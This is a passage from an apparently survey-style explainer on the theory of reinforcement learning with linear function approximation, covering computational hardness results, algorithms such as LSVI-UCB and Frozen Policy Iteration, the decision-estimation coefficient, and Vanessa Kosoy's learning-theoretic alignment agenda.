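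The 2023 theorem is still correct as an "if–then" statement, but its premise is false, so it no longer establishes how long learning must take. The new SAT algorithms do not provide a fast learning algorithm, because the proof only turns learning algorithms into SAT algorithms. Much of the bound may be recoverable, since the new algorithms leave open whether 3-SAT needs, for example, 2^(v^0.9) steps. If it does, even for formulas with few clauses, the same construction should give a bound of roughly exp(d^0.22) when the horizon is long enough.

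The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### Linear values for a whole set of policies

If the Q-function of every policy is linear, a learner with a simulator can find a good policy with few samples and little computation. If only v\* and Q\* are linear, no learner can do this unless NP = RP. Karimi and Tan, in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study the cases in between, where the Q-function is linear for every policy in a given set. The learner has a simulator and must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the set.

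Their first theorem is about greedy policies, which use a second list of features to score each action and take the highest-scoring one. For ε up to 0.05, no algorithm can reach the goal in time polynomial in the horizon and the sizes of both feature lists, unless P = NP. The proof again encodes a 3-SAT formula, but here the agent goes through the variables in order, sets each to true or false, and at the end receives a reward equal to the fraction of clauses it has satisfied. The features keep track of the clauses, and the weights represent the choices the policy will make later. The hardness follows from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum number of satisfied clauses.

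The second theorem is about softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favor those with higher scores. For ε below some small constant, it rules out any randomised algorithm that runs in time substantially below exp(d^(1/3)). The theorem assumed rETH, so it is no longer supported. Karimi and Tan also describe the softmax problem as NP-hard, which would still rule out a polynomial-time algorithm under the usual assumptions.

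They interpret their results as evidence that the problem stays hard when the set includes policies besides the optimal one. The greedy construction doesn't quite show this. Each of its greedy policies gives every variable a fixed value, whatever the agent did before, so one of them is optimal from the starting state, but usually none is optimal from every state. Rewards and transitions are also deterministic, so if Q\* were linear, the known algorithm for deterministic rewards would solve the formula quickly. Q\* is therefore not always linear in these environments, unless P = NP. Linear Q-functions for many policies might still help a learner if those policies included one that is optimal from every state.

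### When exploration is harder than prediction

A practical objection to hardness proofs in general is that people routinely fit neural networks to labelled examples, even though this too is believed to be computationally hard in the worst case. If learning to act is hard only because it includes a prediction problem of this sort, the proof is weak evidence about practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore compare learning to act with prediction in the same environment in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*.

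Block MDPs, like the environments that Krishnamurthy and colleagues study, have a few hidden states behind rich observations. No two hidden states can produce the same observation, so a perfect decoder could always identify the current state from the observation. The agent isn't given the decoder, only a class Φ that contains it. The number of episodes it needs grows with log|Φ| and the size of the hidden MDP, but the running time of the known general algorithms grows with |Φ| itself. If Φ is a class of neural networks with n neurons, |Φ| is exponential in n.

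The matching prediction problem is regression. The learner receives observations with noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state, and must predict the labels of new observations. Earlier work had shown that learning to act in a block MDP is at least as hard as solving this regression problem.

Golowich and colleagues use a problem from cryptography, learning parities with noise, to show that it can be harder. The task is to find a secret string of n bits from samples. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string and one extra bit, which is 1 if the number of positions where both the string and the secret have a 1 is odd. For the secret 1011 and the string 1101, the extra bit is 0, because both have a 1 in two positions, the first and the last. If the extra bits are always correct, slightly more than n samples are usually enough to find the secret by solving linear equations. In the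 noisy version, each extra bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. About n/δ² samples still determine the secret, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it.

A two-step example from the paper shows why exploration can be harder than learning from labels. The hidden state is a single bit, b. Each observation contains a random string, its noisy parity bit (flipped if b is 1), and an encrypted copy of b that makes the state decodable in principle. A learner with labels that reveal b can undo the flip, which leaves an ordinary noisy parity sample. An exploring agent has no labels, but it can add the observations from before and after its own action. This cancels b but combines the noise from both observations. With δ = 0.01, the parity bit is correct 51% of the time for the learner with labels and 50.02% of the time for the agent.

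Golowich and colleagues assume that when the noise is this close to a coin toss, the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. The full construction has a horizon longer than two steps, because even random actions explore well in two steps. Exploration means finding a set of policies that together reach every hidden state reasonably often, regardless of reward. Under the assumption, for any constant C there is a family of block MDPs with horizon H, A actions and S hidden states where exploration takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression.

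The paper's other main theorem concerns agents that seek a reward and can call a regression routine without its running time being counted. Under a different cryptographic assumption, there are block MDPs where such an agent still needs exponential time, unless the routine is exponentially accurate. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states. The agent therefore has no efficient way to produce labels that distinguish the states, and the routine does not help without such labels.

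Golowich and colleagues argue that such comparisons are more relevant to practice than ordinary hardness proofs, because supervised learning by itself is often not the main difficulty. A comparison can also separate easy cases from hard ones. Learning to act reduces to regression if episodes have only one step, if the hidden transitions are deterministic, or if the agent starts with data that cover everything a policy might reach. An ordinary hardness proof would class the deterministic case as hard. Some people hope a pretrained model can provide something close to the data coverage in the third case.

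This is a good reason to prefer such comparisons, but it doesn't make the hard environments realistic. Their observations contain encrypted bits and almost pure noise, and the theorems give no reason to think that a robot's camera images are similar.

### What happens if an assumption falls

| Result | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues (2022), no polynomial time | NP ≠ RP | open |
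| Kane and colleagues (2023), exponential time | rETH | refuted |
| Karimi and Tan, greedy policies | P ≠ NP | open |
| Karimi and Tan, softmax policies | rETH | refuted |
| Golowich and colleagues, exploration harder than regression | noisy parities are hard | open |
| Golowich and colleagues, free regression routine | secure pseudorandom permutations | open |

The refutation surprised specialists. "Nobody I know expected it," Fedor Fomin of the University of Bergen says in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). In the same article, Leslie Goldberg of Oxford says the refutation has no direct impact on P versus NP. Anthropic and OpenAI have since proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but P versus NP is still open (凤凰网, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and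 Sabin, 2026) reports rumors of unpublished results.

The assumption about noisy parities may be less secure. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, lists an early December announcement by Anthropic that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. Some post-quantum schemes rely on problems related to noisy parity, although noisy parity itself does not appear in the headlines.

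A proof that P = NP would remove the basis for every result in the table, since it would also imply NP = RP and break the cryptography. The effect on agents would depend on how fast the resulting algorithm was. A practical algorithm would let the agent that collects clauses choose each new target quickly. It would also speed up any learner that spends its time searching for a hypothesis that fits its data, provided a computer can check the fit quickly. An algorithm as slow as the new ones for 3-SAT would still remove the basis for the results, but it wouldn't help any agent.

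Even if all the unproven assumptions are true, the theorems describe only the worst environments in each class. Ordinary SAT solvers can handle most 100-variable formulas in well under a second, even though each formula has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and an agent could use such a solver to choose its targets. But the 2022 theorem still rules out a guarantee that an agent will find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time whenever v\* and Q\* are linear.

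The exponential sample bounds for a linear Q\* do not depend on any of these assumptions. They apply even to learners with unlimited computing time, so no algorithm can beat them.

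## The view that the right structure restores guarantees

The exponential sample bounds apply to a learner that can assume only that Q\* is linear. Reinforcement learning theorists usually respond by asking which further assumption would have helped. Supervised learners can't predict completely arbitrary labels for inputs they have never seen either, and nobody concludes from this that prediction is hopeless. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) similarly take the lower bound for finite MDPs to show that large problems need extra structure, because the bound grows with the number of states. They assumed a linear MDP and gave the first proof that an online learner with linear features can succeed with polynomially many samples and in polynomial time, without a simulator.

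### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the features determine the transitions and rewards themselves, and not just the value of acting optimally. For each step h there are unknown weights θ_h and a list μ_h of d unknown measures over states, such that for every state x and action a

$$P_h(x' \mid x,a) = \langle \phi(x,a), \mu_h(x')\rangle, \qquad r_h(x,a) = \langle \phi(x,a), \theta_h\rangle,$$

where φ(x, a) is the list of d features.

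In a simple case, a traveller always boards one of d trains. The station and ticket determine the chance of boarding each train. The traveller knows these chances, which are the features, but does not know each train's fixed distribution over next stations. The assumption is strong because where a train goes cannot depend on where the traveller boarded it.

It follows that the expected value of the next state is linear in the features for every function V that assigns values to states:

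$$\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x,a] = \Big\langle \phi(x,a), \sum_{x'} V(x')\,\mu_h(x') \Big\rangle.$$

V can be completely wrong and does not have to be the value of any policy. The Q-function of every policy is therefore linear, and so are the expected regression targets that a learner computes from its own mistaken estimates.

### How LSVI-UCB learns

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to least-squares value iteration. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step to the first, doing the following at each step h:

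1. It takes every past visit to step h and computes a target for it, which is the reward received plus the highest value that the current estimate for step h + 1 gives to any action in the next state.
2. It fits weights w that predict these targets from the features, by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights).
3. It estimates the value of each action as

$$Q_h(x,a) = \min\left\{ \langle \phi(x,a), w\rangle + \beta\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,a)},\; H \right\},$$

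where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past visits.

The agent then plays the episode, taking the action with the highest estimate in each state.

The square root measures how little the agent has explored a direction in feature space. If it has tried (1, 0) a hundred times and never tried (0, 1), the bonus is about β/10 for an action with features (1, 0) and β for one with features (0, 1). The agent therefore favors actions that look good or that it knows little about.

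Choosing β takes some care because the estimate for step h + 1 comes from the same data as the targets for step h, so the errors are not independent. Jin and colleagues handle this by bounding the error for every value function the algorithm could produce. There are few enough of these functions that β of order dH suffices, up to logarithmic factors.

With that β, the estimate is very likely to be at least Q\* everywhere. What the agent loses in an episode is then at most the amount by which it overestimated its own policy, which is roughly twice the sum of the bonuses along its path. The bonuses cannot stay large, because each visit shrinks the bonus in the direction visited and there are only d directions. Over K episodes they add up to about β√(dK) at each step. Multiplying by H steps, with β of order dH, gives

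$$\text{Regret} \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\right) = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{d^3H^3T}\right),$$

where T = HK is the total number of steps. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears. The running time is also independent of the number of states, but it grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Getting within ε of the optimum takes about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. With d = 10, H = 10 and a shortfall ε of 1 out of a possible 10, that is ten million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduced the regret to Õ(d√(H³K)) with LSVI-UCB++, a refined and still fast algorithm that gives less weight to noisier data. This matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

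When the best action always beats the second-best by at least a margin Δ, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of episodes K. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a bound of about d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵ for LSVI-UCB++, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that every algorithm has regret of at least about dH³ log K/Δ on some linear MDP, so the first term of their upper bound is larger than this lower bound by only about a factor of d. The second term is large, though, reaching 10¹¹ when d = H = 10.

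### The step that fails when only Q\* is linear

Steier states the condition for LSVI-UCB as "linear realizability", which is easy to misread as requiring only that Q\* be linear. Under that assumption alone, the exponential lower bounds rule out any such guarantee.

The leaking complete graph does not have linear transitions. In that environment, door b leads from room a to room b with probability p(a, b), and its features are p(a, b)·v(b). Linear transitions would require, for each room b, a vector μ(b) that has an overlap of 1 with v(b) and 0 with the vector of every other door. In d dimensions at most d rooms can have such vectors, but the graph has exponentially many rooms.

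The failure occurs in the regression, whose target may not be linear in the features. An ordinary door gives a reward of −p(a, b)/3 and leads to room b with probability p(a, b), so if the agent values room b at V(b), the expected target is p(a, b)·(V(b) − 1/3). This is linear in the features when V gives the true optimal values, but an agent that has never reached the last step does not know those values. Suppose it gives every room the same value c. The target is then linear only if there is a weight vector whose inner product with every v(b) is exactly c − 1/3. For exponentially many randomly chosen vectors, no such weight vector exists unless c = 1/3.

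More data doesn't remove the error, because even the best linear fit is wrong. The bonus doesn't remove it either, because it accounts only for limited data. The error then carries into the targets for the preceding step.

Jin and colleagues point out that their proof only needs expected next values to be linear for the value functions the algorithm can produce, which is a weaker assumption than fully linear transitions. They also show why the full assumption is hard to avoid. Under mild conditions, if one step of backward computation keeps every linear function linear under every policy, the transitions must be linear.

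### Bellman completeness

Value iteration always assumes the best next action, so it needs a linear result only for that kind of step. This weaker requirement is linear Bellman completeness. For any weights θ there must be weights θ′ such that, for every state and action,

$$\langle \phi_h(x,a), \theta'\rangle = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_h + \max_{a'} \langle \phi_{h+1}(x',a'), \theta\rangle \,\Big|\, x, a\Big].$$

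The assumption covers every linear MDP. It also covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering in which a system evolves linearly and incurs a quadratic penalty for straying from its target (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026, *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*).

Polynomially many samples are enough under Bellman completeness, but the proof for LSVI-UCB no longer works. LSVI-UCB adds a bonus that is the square root of a quadratic function of the features, so the resulting value estimate is not linear, and completeness only guarantees linear backups for linear functions. This isn't a problem in a linear MDP, where the expected next value is linear in the features for any value function. The sample-efficient algorithms under completeness therefore avoid such bonuses. They keep the set of all weight vectors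 consistent with the data and act on the one that predicts the highest value from the initial state. Finding that vector requires solving a hard nonconvex optimization problem in every round.

Fast algorithms are so far known only for special cases. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of actions, but its running time is exponential in that number. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) allowed many actions when transitions are deterministic, but relied on a subroutine that maximizes a linear function over the features of all states and actions at once. Mhammedi and colleagues removed that subroutine. Their algorithm goes through the steps in order and builds a small set of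 policies whose feature vectors span everything the agent can reach. It also estimates the immediate rewards first, then plans as if those estimates were exact. The agent only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by listing the actions if there are finitely many. The July 2026 version of their paper still describes the general case, with random transitions and many actions, as open.

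Adding a feature can destroy completeness. Suppose a car's features are complete, and an engineer adds one for the color of the traffic light ahead. Completeness now requires the old features and the light's current color to predict its expected color at the next step. If the next color depends on a timer that the features leave out, completeness fails, even if the light doesn't affect the reward.

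### Linear Q-functions for every policy, and Frozen Policy Iteration

If the Q-function of every policy is linear in a set of features, it remains linear when more features are added, because the new ones can be given zero weight. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, regard this as a practical advantage over completeness, because modern systems use networks with billions of parameters and choosing exactly the right features may be infeasible.

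They also give a small example that separates the two assumptions. Two actions with identical features lead to different states, and every policy's Q-function is linear as long as the two states have the same value. Completeness still fails, because it must also hold for a hypothetical value function that assigns 1 to one state and 0 to the other. The backup of that function differs between the two actions, but a linear function must give them the same value because their features are identical.

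Fast algorithms for this setting have existed for some time for learners that have a simulator or can at least return to visited states. For online learners, Weisz's 2023 algorithm needs only polynomially many samples, but it requires solving an intractable optimization problem. The assumption has to cover bad policies too, because *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* shows that the problem is NP-hard when the assumption holds only for a chosen set of policies.

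Frozen Policy Iteration, from March 2026, is the first fast online algorithm for this setting. It works for environments with deterministic transitions, though starting states and rewards can be random. Policy iteration estimates the current policy's Q-function from the total rewards the agent collects by following that policy. When the policy changes, the old totals still reflect the previous policy. Earlier algorithms returned to the same states to collect new totals, but an online learner with random starting states may never see the same state twice.

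The algorithm avoids going back by being selective about what it stores.

1. In each state, the agent checks whether its data cover the features of every action well enough for an accurate estimate. If some action is not covered, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.
2. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. It stores that state and action with the total reward from there on, and discards the rest of the episode.
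3. Once the data cover every action in a state, the agent freezes its choice there. Later data no longer change it.

After the stored step, the agent visited only states where its choice was already fixed. Since transitions are deterministic, every later policy would follow the same path from that point, so the stored total stays valid.

Each stored entry covers a new part of feature space, so the number of entries is limited. Ke and colleagues prove that at most about d²H⁴/ε² episodes fall short of the optimum by more than ε. A version with several accuracy levels has regret Õ(√(d²H⁶T)) over T episodes, which is optimal for H = 1.

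They also tested the algorithm on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright. Averaged over five runs, it learned better with freezing than without. To save memory, they stored only the latest 20 covariance matrices for each step, so the program was not exactly the algorithm in the theorem.

The proof depends on deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, one path that stays in frozen states does not show that other paths from the same point would too. Ke and colleagues leave the random case open.

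### Bellman rank and its relatives

Researchers have also looked for a single number that explains why different assumptions work. One proposal is the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the average difference, when the policy is run up to step h, between the candidate's prediction at that step and the reward plus its prediction for the next state.

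A low rank means that a few well-chosen policies expose the errors of every wrong candidate. An algorithm called Olive uses this by following the most optimistic remaining candidate. If the reward is as high as predicted, Olive stops. Otherwise, the candidate has a nonzero average error at some step, and Olive discards every candidate with a nonzero average error at that step. The rank limits how many times this can happen. In a linear MDP the rank is at most d. For the silent keypad the rank is exponential in the length of the code, because disproving the claim that a particular code opens the door requires trying that code.

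The Bellman-eluder dimension extends the idea to functions that have no useful matrix rank. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each can reveal an error that the earlier ones did not. The best-known regret guarantee based on it also assumes Bellman completeness. In a bilinear class, the learner can measure an error that factors into a vector for the candidate and a vector for the policy that collected the data. One example is an environment in which v\* and Q\* are both linear in every state.

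These measures reduce the number of samples but not necessarily the amount of computation. Olive has to search a huge set of candidates in each round. Kane and colleagues' 3-SAT environments belong to a bilinear class, so no algorithm can be fast for all bilinear classes unless NP = RP.

### Keeping only a linear Q\*

Other ways around the lower bounds keep the assumption about Q\* and restrict something else. If transitions, rewards and the starting state are deterministic, the agent can act on the most optimistic weights that fit its data. Each episode then either earns the total reward the agent predicted or gives it a new exact equation for the unknown weights. With d weights for each of H steps, about dH episodes are enough. Deterministic transitions alone do not suffice, because the hard hidden-string environments of Weisz and colleagues also have them.

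A constant gap between the best and second-best action makes learning efficient when the learner has a generative model, but not when it learns online. Wang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which, added to the gap, is enough to guarantee efficient online learning.

The low-variance condition requires a constant C such that, for every policy π and every step,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V^{*} - V^{\pi})^2\big] \le C\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V^{*} - V^{\pi}]\big)^2,$$

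with the average taken over the states that π reaches at that step. This prevents a policy's losses from being concentrated in very rare states. If π loses anything only with probability q, then C must be at least 1/q. In the 40-step leaking graph, some policies lose reward at the last step only if they are still in a room, so C has to be at least about 550 billion.

The other condition, hypercontractivity, restricts the distribution of the features. For every policy and every direction in feature space, the average fourth power of the features' component in that direction must be at most a constant times the square of that component's average square. Gaussian distributions satisfy this, as do uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube. Under either condition, a few badly wrong regression targets cannot go undetected among many correct ones. The number of episodes needed is polynomial and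 does not depend on the number of actions.

| Assumption | Access | Samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | online | polynomial | fast |
| Linear Bellman completeness | online | polynomial | fast with few actions or deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| Linear Q for every policy | online | polynomial | fast with deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| Linear Q for every policy | simulator or return to visited states | polynomial | fast |
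| Low Bellman rank, low Bellman-eluder dimension or bilinear class | online | polynomial | no general fast algorithm |
| Linear Q\*, everything deterministic | online | polynomial | fast |
| Linear Q\*, constant gap | generative model | polynomial | fast |
| Linear Q\*, constant gap, low variance or hypercontractive features | online | polynomial | fast if the agent can list its actions |

### When is interactive learning possible at all?

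All these assumptions are sufficient for efficient learning, but none is necessary. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, looked for a quantity that settles the matter in both directions. In their framework a decision is a whole policy, and a model M gives the distribution of what the learner observes after each decision. The learner knows a class 𝓜 that contains the true model. For a guess M̄ at the true model, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is

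$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M, \bar M) = \min_{p}\,\max_{M \in \mathcal M}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[ f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \gamma\, D^2\big(M(\pi), \bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here f^M(π) is the expected reward of π in M, and π_M is the best decision in M. The squared Hellinger distance D² is 0 if M and M̄ predict the same observations and 2 if their predictions never overlap.

The formula describes a game in which the learner picks a distribution p over decisions and an opponent then picks the true model. The learner's loss is its regret minus a credit for decisions that would show its guess of the model to be wrong. If the DEC is small, the learner can find decisions that either earn nearly the best reward or give it information about the true model. If the DEC is large, the opponent can pick a model that is almost indistinguishable from the guess but under which the learner loses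 reward.

For a silent keypad with N possible codes, let the guess be that no code works. If code c is in fact correct, only trying c reveals this, and the learner does so with probability p(c). The payoff is then 1 − p(c)·(1 + 2γ). The learner's best choice is to try all codes equally often, which gives

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma = 1 - \frac{1 + 2\gamma}{N}$$

until this reaches zero. With three digits it does so at γ = 3.5, and with forty at about γ = 550 billion. If failed attempts showed where they went wrong, many decisions would earn the credit and the coefficient would fall much sooner.

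In simplified form, and up to logarithmic factors, Foster and colleagues prove that over T rounds

$$\max_\gamma \min\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma T,\; \gamma\} \;\lesssim\; \text{Regret} \;\lesssim\; \min_\gamma \max\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma T,\; \gamma\cdot \mathrm{est}\}.$$

The quantity est measures how hard it is to estimate a model from the class, and is at most log|𝓜| for a finite class. When there are A slot machines, the DEC is about A/γ, and the lower bound gives the familiar √(AT). The upper bound comes from an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. It fits a model to the data so far, uses that model as the guess, solves the game and samples a decision from the solution. The algorithm is fast only if the game is easy to solve.

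The lower bound is exponential in d for a linear Q\* and of order d when everything is deterministic, which reproduces the contrast between hard and easy classes. Foster and colleagues also show that the DEC stays small under any one of three conditions: a low Bellman rank, a low Bellman-eluder dimension or a bilinear structure.

The two bounds did not fully match. The lower bound originally considered only alternatives whose best reward is close to that of the guess. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed this restriction with a version of the DEC that puts a hard limit on the distance between model and guess. The bounds then differed only by the factor est. This factor can be necessary, as it is for linear bandits, where the DEC accounts for d/ε² rounds but d²/ε² are required.

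Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, added a measure of how hard it is to estimate a good decision. With this addition, the lower bound matches the upper bound up to polynomial factors if the class of models is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Classes of MDPs usually aren't convex. If a hidden coin toss picks one of two MDPs at the start of each episode, the history can reveal which one was picked, so the mixture is generally not an MDP. For structured bandits, Chen and colleagues also characterize exactly which problems are learnable in finite time, but their upper and lower bounds on that time can differ exponentially.

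The gap remained in the general case in January 2025, when *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) described it as a factor of log|𝓜| and narrowed it for some tasks, such as choosing among m hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the DEC to models that only partly specify the environment's behavior, and *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) extends it to MDPs in which an adversary can change the rewards.

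The DEC makes the structural view precise by measuring how hard a given class of models is. It doesn't show that the true environment belongs to a class with a small DEC, so that claim needs a separate justification.

### Which assumptions fit an open-ended environment?

Deterministic transitions are realistic for many games and simulators. Ke and colleagues note that in standard control and robotics benchmarks the randomness lies mainly in the starting position, and that Atari games are deterministic unless the experimenter adds noise. A program in a closed software sandbox may also qualify. An agent that deals with people, markets or weather does not, because it would see only part of the world's state even if the world were deterministic. The guarantee that assumes only a constant gap also fits simulators, since it needs a generative model or some way to return to earlier states. Bellman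 completeness suits small control problems with known physics, where an engineer can work out the features by hand.

The low-variance condition looks particularly doubtful for an agent that has to be safe. It covers every policy, and in an open world some policies will almost always do well but cause a disaster once in a million runs, which is the kind of failure a safety guarantee is mostly meant to guard against. If such a policy loses nothing the rest of the time, C is at least a million.

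The linear MDP is a less clear case, because every finite MDP is linear if it has one feature per state-action pair. The silent keypad is then also a linear MDP, with a number of features exponential in the length of the code. An engineer therefore has to defend the claim that a manageable number of known features determines the probability of every possible next event, including events the agent has never encountered. That claim is plausible for a warehouse robot with a short list of things that can go wrong, but hard to believe for an assistant with internet access.

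Even with a manageable number of features, a guarantee can require a very large number of episodes. With 10,000 features, a horizon of 40 and a tolerated shortfall of 1 out of 40, the leading term of the near-optimal rate for linear MDPs is about six trillion episodes. The assumption that every policy has a linear Q-function becomes more plausible as engineers add features, but the bound for Frozen Policy Iteration grows with the square of the number of features. With a billion features, a horizon of 100 and a tolerated shortfall of 1, that bound is 10²⁶ episodes.

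Low Bellman rank is perhaps the best structural assumption for an open-ended environment, because nobody has to name the right features in advance. The guarantee holds if a rich class of functions contains the right one and only a few hidden factors drive what happens. But nobody can tell the rank of an unfamiliar environment by inspecting it, and the known general algorithms are too slow to run.

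Testing an assumption on data can refute it but not confirm it. Steier suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the assumption is wrong. Even if they don't, the assumption may still fail in states that a random policy almost never reaches, and in a keypad environment those are the only states that matter.

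The online guarantees in the table also assume that the environment resets after each episode, so the agent can fail millions of times and try again. Without resets, the agent does not get these retries, even if the structural assumption is correct.

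## The view that general agents need a new kind of guarantee

Theorists often find structural assumptions by asking what a proof needs. Vanessa Kosoy instead asks what a general agent would have to assume about the world to learn from it with limited data and computing power, and what anyone could then prove about its behavior. She thinks the password game shows that theorists have been stating guarantees in the wrong form and need to find a better one.

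### Alignment as a theorem

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, researchers could design an AI and prove, within a mathematical model, that it is aligned. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares such a proof to a security proof in cryptography, which shows engineers which assumptions to check, even though it does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Without a proof, the case for safety is a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may hide an assumption. Some of the assumptions in an alignment theorem would concern people and hardware, so checking them would take cognitive science and physics as well as computer science.

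The theorem also needs a definition of "aligned". Kosoy suggests that an AI is aligned if it comes close to maximizing the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and update them on more evidence. A common objection is that people do not have coherent utility functions. Kosoy answers that "aligned" makes sense only if people have more or less well-defined values. She adds that a model can be useful without being exact, just as astronomers can talk about the sun's center of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

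Kosoy has also sketched a complete alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would pick out the agents in it, identify the user among them, infer what the user wants and pursue it. The sketch is still informal, and she considers the case for a theory of agents much stronger than the case for this method.

### From average performance to each environment

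Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition, no agent does better on average under those weights. But no computer can run AIXI, and it comes with no guarantee for any particular environment.

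Kosoy demands a guarantee in each environment partly because she defines learning a fact as coming to behave optimally given that fact. She also points out that natural selection favored people who could gather berries and run away from lions, yet their descendants can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that general agents satisfy some guarantee that extends beyond the environments that shaped them.

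A guarantee on average regret implies only a weak guarantee for each environment. An agent's expected regret against the best policy for an environment is never negative, so if the average over the prior is R, the regret in an environment with prior probability p is at most R/p. Under a prior that favors short descriptions, an environment that takes K bits to describe has a probability of roughly 2^−K. For K = 100, the regret could be about 10³⁰ times the average.

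### What the tractable classes lack

An agent can approach the best average performance in polynomial time for some priors, such as those over MDPs with few states or MDPs with linear features. Kosoy finds all of these priors inadequate for a general agent.

They exclude traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo, although in the real world jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. When a prior includes traps, even approximating the policy that is best on average is NP-hard. This is true even if the prior contains only a few small deterministic hypotheses.

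They also usually lack a preference for simple hypotheses. A learner that fills in a table of transition probabilities estimates each row separately. If a building has 1,000 identical doors, this learner needs as much data as it would if every door worked differently.

Finally, finite MDPs are too limited to describe the world. A kitchen with 20 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10²⁰ states. Planning time and data requirements for a general finite MDP both grow with the number of states, so a table is useless even for a kitchen this small.

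AIXI has the opposite problem. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which can describe any computable environment but may run for a very long time or never stop. Cutting programs off after a set time makes the agent computable but usually still intractable. Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a program is built from its parts.

### The frugal universal prior

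What Kosoy proposes instead is a "frugal universal prior", a way of weighting hypotheses that would have four properties:

1. Hypotheses with simpler descriptions get more weight.
2. The hypotheses include models sophisticated enough for the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find an approximately optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the agent's history and the length of the hypothesis's description.
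4. If there are no traps, a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time has a good regret bound.

The main change from finite MDPs is that the bound depends on the length of the description, not the number of states. A table for the kitchen scene needs 10²⁰ rows, but a description in a suitable language might fit on a page.

The password game rules out one form of regret bound, so a guarantee for general agents must take another. Kosoy suggests separating the structure in an environment from its randomness, using a measure called sophistication. One writes the environment's description as a program that halts on every input, plus a particular input, with the two together almost as short as possible. The length of the shortest such program measures the structure, and the remaining bits count as random. For a keypad with a 40-bit password, the program describes the keypad and the input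 is the password. A regret bound could then treat the two parts differently, so that an agent is not penalized for failing to guess bits it could find only by brute force. Kosoy hopes that such a bound exists, but it has not yet been proved.

### Two candidate languages

A frugal prior needs a language that can describe large models briefly by building them from parts. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations for combining parts. The first runs them side by side without letting them affect one another. The second stacks processes that run at different speeds, so that a slow process might determine which room a robot is in while a fast one governs its movements inside the room. Kosoy thinks this hierarchy also gives a natural definition of instrumental value. For instance, reaching the door has value at the fast level only because the slow plan requires leaving the room.

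In this language, an algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description length, which is the third property on the list. Researchers still have to prove regret bounds, first for some algorithm, however slow, and then for efficient ones. The language also does not yet specify how the agent's observations and actions relate to the model's states. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished draft on the subject by researchers she had mentored. She hoped they would finish it during 2025.

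The other candidate is string machines, which are diagrams of connected transducers. A transducer reads an input and constructs an output while moving between internal states. Some transducers in a string machine can build further machines and run them.

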